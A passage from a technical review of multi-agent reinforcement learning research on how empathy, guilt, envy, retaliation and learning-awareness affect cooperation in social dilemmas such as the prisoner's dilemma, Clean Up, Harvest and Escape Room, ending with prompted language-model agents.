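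Weis and colleagues then separated the process into steps. An agent trained only on the scripted partners learned to find the best reply to each within a single game. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. Two agents that had learned to extort became cooperative when trained against each other. With the full mixture of partners, cooperation emerged within a single training run, and the results held across 10 random seeds.

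Agents ended up defecting if they trained only with another learning agent, or if they knew from the start of each game who their partner was. The second result resembles the reputation argument, in which doubt about the partner also sustains cooperation, but the mechanism is different. An agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so the other agent has no adaptation to influence.

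These experiments show that self-interested agents can cooperate without caring about each other, if each can respond to the other's influence. The experiments didn't include empathic partners. A partner with strong, fixed empathy already cooperates, so a learning-aware agent would have no reason to teach it to cooperate and would get the most reward by defecting against it.

### Making cooperation foolproof

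Another approach is to design learners so that a strategist can't gain by using a different algorithm. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, call a set of learning algorithms a learning equilibrium if no player can raise its long-run average payoff by switching. Their method, FCL, achieves this in symmetric repeated games, where no player has a built-in advantage.

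FCL learns how to maximise the players' total payoff, how much each player could gain by deviating, and how to hold a deviator's payoff as low as possible. It begins by cooperating. If a player deviates, the others punish it for

K = (defection payoff − cooperation payoff)/(cooperation payoff − punishment payoff)

rounds, rounded up, and then return to cooperation. This is the condition for K rounds of punishment with γ set to 1. The standard payoffs give K = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, which only makes a strategist indifferent, because a round at 5 and a round at 1 average 3. Jacq and colleagues found that adding one more round made FCL noticeably more robust against selfish learners. With two rounds of punishment, the deviator's average falls to 2.33.

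Under FCL, players can cooperate by choosing different actions. In one test game, mutual cooperation gave each player −1, but a player that defected on a cooperator got 10 and the cooperator got −3. The best fair arrangement is to take turns defecting, which gives each player an average of 3.5. FCL finds such arrangements by rotating the players' roles from one game to the next. AEL would not, because its utilities favour mutual cooperation only when 2R > T + S.

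In tests on small matrix and grid games, neither a Q-learner nor a policy-gradient learner ever earned more against FCL than another copy of FCL did. In a three-player game about sharing a cake, a Q-learner facing two FCL agents learned to share. Morri and colleagues nevertheless judge that FCL mostly prevents exploitation, and that it induces cooperation in ordinary learners only when several copies play in the same game.

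The proof covers any opposing algorithm, including a strategist's, but it concerns long-run averages. An impatient strategist could still gain by defecting, and any player can profit while FCL is learning the game. The method also relies on FCL agents seeing every player's actions and rewards and sharing a schedule for exploring, so that they don't mistake an experiment for a defection. Jacq and colleagues also assume that no two players deviate together.

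Agents may need some access to other players' behaviour to cooperate efficiently without being exploited. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) studies completely uncoupled learning, in which each player adjusts only to its own past actions and payoffs. One such rule leads a group to the highest total payoff if everyone follows it, but a single strategic player can exploit the group by switching to a self-serving rule. The paper also proves that no completely uncoupled rule can guarantee the highest total payoff without giving players a reason to deviate.

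In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché (2020) dropped the assumption that agents can fully observe each other's policies. Their agents, called L-TFT, follow an agreed plan for maximising a measure of joint welfare and have to infer from a partner's behaviour whether its learning algorithm follows that plan too. In two sequential social dilemmas, L-TFT agents cooperated with copies of themselves, punished learning algorithms that defected, and mostly avoided being exploited.

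## Empathy when rewards are hidden or agents are many

An agent has to know its partner's payoff to give it any weight. Most empathic learners, including AEL, receive that payoff as a number. Assuming this access is mild in a matrix game, because anyone who knows the payoff table and sees both moves can look up what the partner earned. Clean Up has no such table, and outside a simulation there is usually no reward signal to read. Mohamed and colleagues point out that self-driving cars from different manufacturers have no reason to report their objectives to each other. So when agents that read each other's rewards learn to cooperate, this doesn't show that they could have learned to do so without that access.

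An agent that can't see its partner's reward has to estimate how its partner is doing, usually from its own experience. RQA does this in matrix games by swapping the two players' moves in its own value function. Doing the same on a grid requires a more complex method.

### Imagining the other's position

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that learns two value functions. The first is an ordinary Q-function for its own rewards. To train the second, the program constructs an imagined state after each step in which the agent and the other party have traded places, and uses the first function to rate it. The second function then moves towards

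selfishness × [r + γ max Q(next state)] + (1 − selfishness) × γ max Q(next state with places swapped),

and the agent takes the action that this second function rates highest. A selfishness of 0.5 corresponds roughly to e = 1, and 0.25 to e = 3.

In one test, a robot received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in operation while a cat wandered about at random. When the two collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, while the cat left the room if it was harmed. Since the cat was the only danger, a selfish robot benefited from harming it. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it.

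In a second test, a robot and a human collected nine batteries, each worth less to its collector than the one before. The division was most equal at a selfishness of 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot got fewer batteries than the human.

The cat and the human moved at random and never learned, so neither test shows whether two empathic agents would cooperate or whether a selfish partner would exploit an empathic one. The swap also relied on hand-written rules that located the cat even when the robot couldn't see it. An agent's own experience can also mislead it about what benefits others. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would do nothing for a cat.

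### Seeing a need and being affected by it

Knowing how a partner is doing is separate from caring about it. Yoshida and Man (2024) tested the two separately in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, using agents that try to keep an internal energy level near a set point. An agent's "drive" increases as its energy level moves away from that point, and the agent earns reward by reducing its drive.

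Their simplest game copies an experiment with capuchin monkeys. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it on. The other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either High or Low, and without food it falls from High to Low with 10% probability at each step. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps. In two of the four conditions, the Possessor's drive included half of the Partner's drive (e = 0.5).

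| | Possessor can't see the Partner's energy | Possessor sees the Partner's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Own drive only | rarely passes food | rarely passes food |
| Own drive + half the Partner's | passes food often, whatever the need | passes food mainly when the Partner is Low |

Seeing the need had no effect by itself, which matches Albarracin and colleagues' finding that predicting a partner doesn't make short-sighted agents cooperate if they lack concern. Among agents that did care, seeing the need made their help more accurate. Coupling was also necessary in two other games where the agents moved around, one on a line and one in an open field.

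*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) gives numbers for the food game that show how little concern for the Partner it requires. Being Low instead of High raises an agent's drive by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. A High Possessor that passes food to a Low Partner lowers the Partner's drive by 2.9 but takes a 10% risk of becoming Low, which raises its own expected drive by 0.29. Counting only that step, any weight above 0.1 on the Partner's drive is enough to justify passing. If both are Low, the Possessor gives up as large a reduction in drive as the Partner gains, so an agent with a weight of 0.5 should eat first.

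The 2025 paper also removes the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. A fixed function, shared by all agents, turns each agent's internal state into an outward "expression", a list of five numbers. The Possessor learns to infer its internal state from its own expressions, then applies the same decoder to the Partner's expressions. It learned to help as its decoding improved. The method depends on both agents expressing the same state in the same way.

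### Guilt and envy

Inequity aversion, the preference that Hughes and colleagues brought to Clean Up, does require the others' rewards. Their agents see a running sum of every player's recent rewards, because rewards in a long game arrive at different times. The utility is

own reward − g × (average lead over the others) − v × (average shortfall behind the others),

where g is a guilt weight and v an envy weight.

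With two players in a matrix game, this amounts to an empathy weight that depends on who is ahead. An agent that is ahead values (1 − g) × own payoff + g × partner's payoff, so e = g/(1 − g). An agent that is behind has e = −v/(1 + v), which is counter-empathy. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5g and mutual cooperation is worth 3, so exploitation is no better once g reaches 0.4. Guilt never makes an agent prefer being exploited to mutual defection, because an exploited agent isn't ahead. Guilt above 0.4 therefore turns the game into a stag hunt, which no fixed empathy weight can do with these payoffs.

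In Clean Up, guilt raised cooperation and envy didn't. Hughes and colleagues explain that guilt penalizes an agent as soon as it free-rides, so the agent doesn't have to learn that dirty water leads to fewer apples much later. In Harvest, where apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back in a bare patch, envy helped far more than guilt. This counter-empathic motive improved the group's behaviour even when only one agent had it and the other four were ordinary self-interested learners, because the envious agent used its beam to punish those who took too much.

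### Judging others by one's own rewards

Mohamed and colleagues keep social preferences like these but replace the others' rewards with estimates. During training, each agent receives the others' observations and actions, but only its own reward. It learns a model that predicts its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation. It then applies that model to another agent's experience to estimate the reward it would have received in the other's place. Mohamed and colleagues call this self-reference. The method recovers the other agent's true reward if the same events reward every agent equally, as they do in the main experiments.

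An agent that only cleans might forget the reward for an apple, so each agent stores its own rewarded experiences and keeps training the model on them.

The estimates can enter learning in two places. Self-Referenced Reward (SRR) adds the social preference to the agent's reward, so the critic also learns to predict it. Self-Referenced Advantage (SRA) leaves the reward and the critic unchanged and adjusts only how strongly each action is reinforced. For each other agent, the learning agent calculates how much better or worse things went than its own critic would have predicted in that agent's position. It then adds the average of these scores to its own advantage.

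Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward by opening a door, and another agent walks through it for a reward of 10. Under SRR, the first agent's reward for that step includes a share of the estimated 10. Under SRA, its reward is still −1, but SRA reinforces opening the door because the other agent did better than expected. An error in the estimates distorts both the policy and the critic under SRR, but only the policy update under SRA.

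SRR can also include a look-ahead, which adds the future reward that the agent's own critic would estimate in the other agent's position. For example, an agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing yet, but apples are about to grow for it.

### Results in three games

The door comes from Escape Room. With five agents, three have to pull a lever in the same step, losing 1 each, before the other two can leave and gain 10 each, so the best possible total is 17. The second game is Clean Up, and the third is Commons Harvest, a seven-player relative of Harvest. In Commons Harvest, players lose 1 when they fire the beam and 50 when they are hit.

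The table shows the group's total return, with the poorest agent's return in brackets, averaged over eight runs not used for tuning. "Benevolent" agents value the others' average outcome.

| Agents | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | −0.3 (−0.3) | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 1,530 (0) | 657 (0.6) |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 (−1) | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
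| Benevolent, SRA | 15.7 (−1) | 1,286 (83) | 416 (8.5) |
| Inequity-averse, SRR with look-ahead | 17.0 (−1) | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0.3) |

In Escape Room and Clean Up, agents that never saw others' rewards performed about as well as agents that did, and far better than plain PPO. In Clean Up, the inequity-averse SRR agents even collected more than inequity-averse agents that saw the true rewards.

The look-ahead, rather than the hiding of rewards, probably explains that last result. With true rewards, an agent that has just eaten looks far better off than one that is cleaning, and if its guilt is strong it stops eating. The look-ahead corrects this misjudgement, and it roughly doubled the SRR group's harvest. Without it, the group would have collected about 680, less than the 964 collected with true rewards. A fair comparison would give the look-ahead to both groups.

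Commons Harvest is the exception. Benevolent agents with true rewards collected 657 apples, and agents with a preference that fixes the ratio between their own and others' outcomes collected 744, while the best self-referenced group collected 416. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the gap to poor reward estimates. The reward model relies on image features that the policy learned for other purposes, and the beam's large penalty dominates what the model learns.

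The extra apples went almost entirely to one agent, which took about 560 of the 657. Nash welfare, which is low when any agent gets little, was 6 for this group, 36 for benevolent SRA and 30 for plain PPO. But a control group whose agents ignored each other scored highest, at 42, so a fair division in this game is not evidence that the agents care about each other.

### Different tastes and narrower views

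Mohamed and colleagues then dropped the assumption that all agents value rewards equally. They made an apple worth 2 to two of the five Clean Up agents and 1 to the rest, so an agent's estimate of another's reward could be wrong by a factor of two. The poorest agent still earned more with self-reference than with true rewards (101 versus 1 under benevolence, and 224 versus 117 under inequity aversion), while the group's total reward was similar either way.

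This was an easy test because even the agents that saw the true values didn't act on them. Those that valued apples more ate about as many as the others, so misjudging another agent's tastes could do little harm. The test also didn't cover agents that earn rewards from different events, like the robot and the cat, where an agent's own reward model doesn't help it estimate the other's rewards.

Limiting each Clean Up agent's view to a 15-by-15 window around itself did more damage. Benevolent SRA still collected about 1,280 apples, but inequity-averse SRR with the look-ahead collected none. The look-ahead made the critic evaluate positions in parts of the map that it had never learned to value from that window. Removing the look-ahead raised the harvest to 111, and adding it to agents with true rewards cut their harvest from 573 to zero. The reward estimates did not cause the failure, since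 their correlation with the true rewards stayed at 0.98 or above.

### Who does the unrewarded work

In Escape Room, every group that learned to escape settled into fixed roles. In every episode, the same two agents left with a reward of 10 each and the same three took a penalty. The group's total reward is 17 whether or not the agents rotate, so taking turns does not raise a benevolent agent's objective.

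Mohamed and colleagues got the agents to share the lever by giving each one a record of everyone's average estimated return over past episodes. An agent that had been ahead received less credit for new gains. With this record, five inequity-averse agents shared the lever in all eight runs, and the poorest agent gained 1.27 per episode instead of losing 1.

The total fell to about 13, because the agents shared the work without coordinating it. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled together in only

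10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 18%

of episodes. Better information about who had paid in the past didn't help. The agents needed a way to agree on who would pull this time.

In Clean Up, how the agents divided the cleaning depended on the preference. The two poorest agents did 89% of it under benevolent SRA and 51% under inequity-averse SRR with the look-ahead, which is fairly close to the 40% they would do in an equal split.

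All the agents in each of these groups had the same kind of preference, so the experiments don't show what a self-interested learner would do among them. The results for fixed concern suggest it would leave the cleaning to the others.

### More than two agents

A small public goods game shows why retaliation works less well in groups. Five players each have 1 unit, which they can keep or contribute. Contributions double and everyone gets an equal share, so each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player. If all contribute, each ends up with 2. If one free-rides, that player gets 2.6 and the others get 1.6.

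Suppose one contributor retaliates by withholding its own unit. The free-rider loses 0.4, but so does each of the three remaining contributors, so three quarters of the harm falls on bystanders. The retaliator gains 0.6 and looks like a second free-rider. If the others also retaliate against anyone who withholds, contributions collapse. A single retaliator doesn't deter the free-rider, which gained 0.6 by free-riding and loses only 0.4.

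A player that measures only its own loss, as RQA does, can't tell who the free-rider is, because the shortfall is 0.4 whoever caused it. To find out, it has to watch what each player does or estimate each player's effect separately, as LASE does. In Harvest, one envious agent could discipline four others without harming bystanders because its beam has a single target.

Punishers can also start feuds. When all seven agents in Commons Harvest were inequity-averse and had true rewards, they finished at −1,935, a total that only the beam can produce. Each hit subtracts 50 from its target's reward, which probably left the target far behind the rest and gave it a reason to fire too.

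Group size also changes how much concern an agent needs in order to cooperate. In the public goods game with five players, contributing costs a player 0.6 and gives the others 1.6 in total, so an agent that adds up their payoffs contributes when e is at least 0.375. With ten players the threshold rises only to 0.44. An agent that values the others' *average* payoff needs a weight of 1.5 with five players and 4 with ten, because each contribution raises the average only slightly. SRA also averages over the others. In Escape Room, benevolent SRA reached at least two thirds of the best total with up to ten agents and earned nothing with twelve.

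Group totals can also hide larger inequalities when there are more agents. With seven agents in Clean Up, benevolent agents with true rewards collected a total of 2,609 apples. Five of them earned between 401 and 568 each, and the other two earned nothing.

Having many partners weakens retaliation even when every game has only two players. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 self-interested Q-learners on networks, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against randomly chosen neighbours. With the payoffs they used, a learner that always faced tit-for-tat would need a discount factor of only 0.2 to cooperate, and the learners' discount factor was 0.99. Yet on random networks where each pair was linked with a probability above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. A learner with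 many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy twice in a row, so after defecting, it often next meets a partner other than the one that would have punished it.

When the learners could choose their partners, cooperation spread in most settings, but the records of past moves also helped defectors. With records of five or ten moves, defectors learned to pick unconditional cooperators, whose records show almost only cooperation, and to avoid retaliators, whose records contain defections. This delayed cooperation until the exploited agents had learned to retaliate. When learners saw only a partner's last move and its identity, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. An agent with strong fixed empathy would have the record most attractive to defectors.

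### Language-model agents

A researcher can also make a language model altruistic or selfish by describing the role in its prompt. An empathic learner receives an objective and has to learn which behaviour achieves it, whereas a prompted agent receives something closer to a description of the behaviour, and its parameters don't change during the game.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) illustrates the difference with a repeated Diner's Dilemma, in which people who split a bill equally are each tempted to order an expensive meal. Each agent's prompt described a strategy, and the model's choice matched that strategy every time. The mix of strategies changed over ten rounds through an imitation rule that the researchers had programmed.

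An agent prompted to be "selfish" may defect because it is following its description, without having found that defection earns it more. Mixing such agents with prompted altruists mostly tests how the model interprets the two roles. To learn whether self-interest leads a language model to cooperate with an empathic partner, a researcher would have to give the model only the payoffs and the goal of maximising its own, let it choose a strategy, and track how often both agents cooperate over successive rounds.
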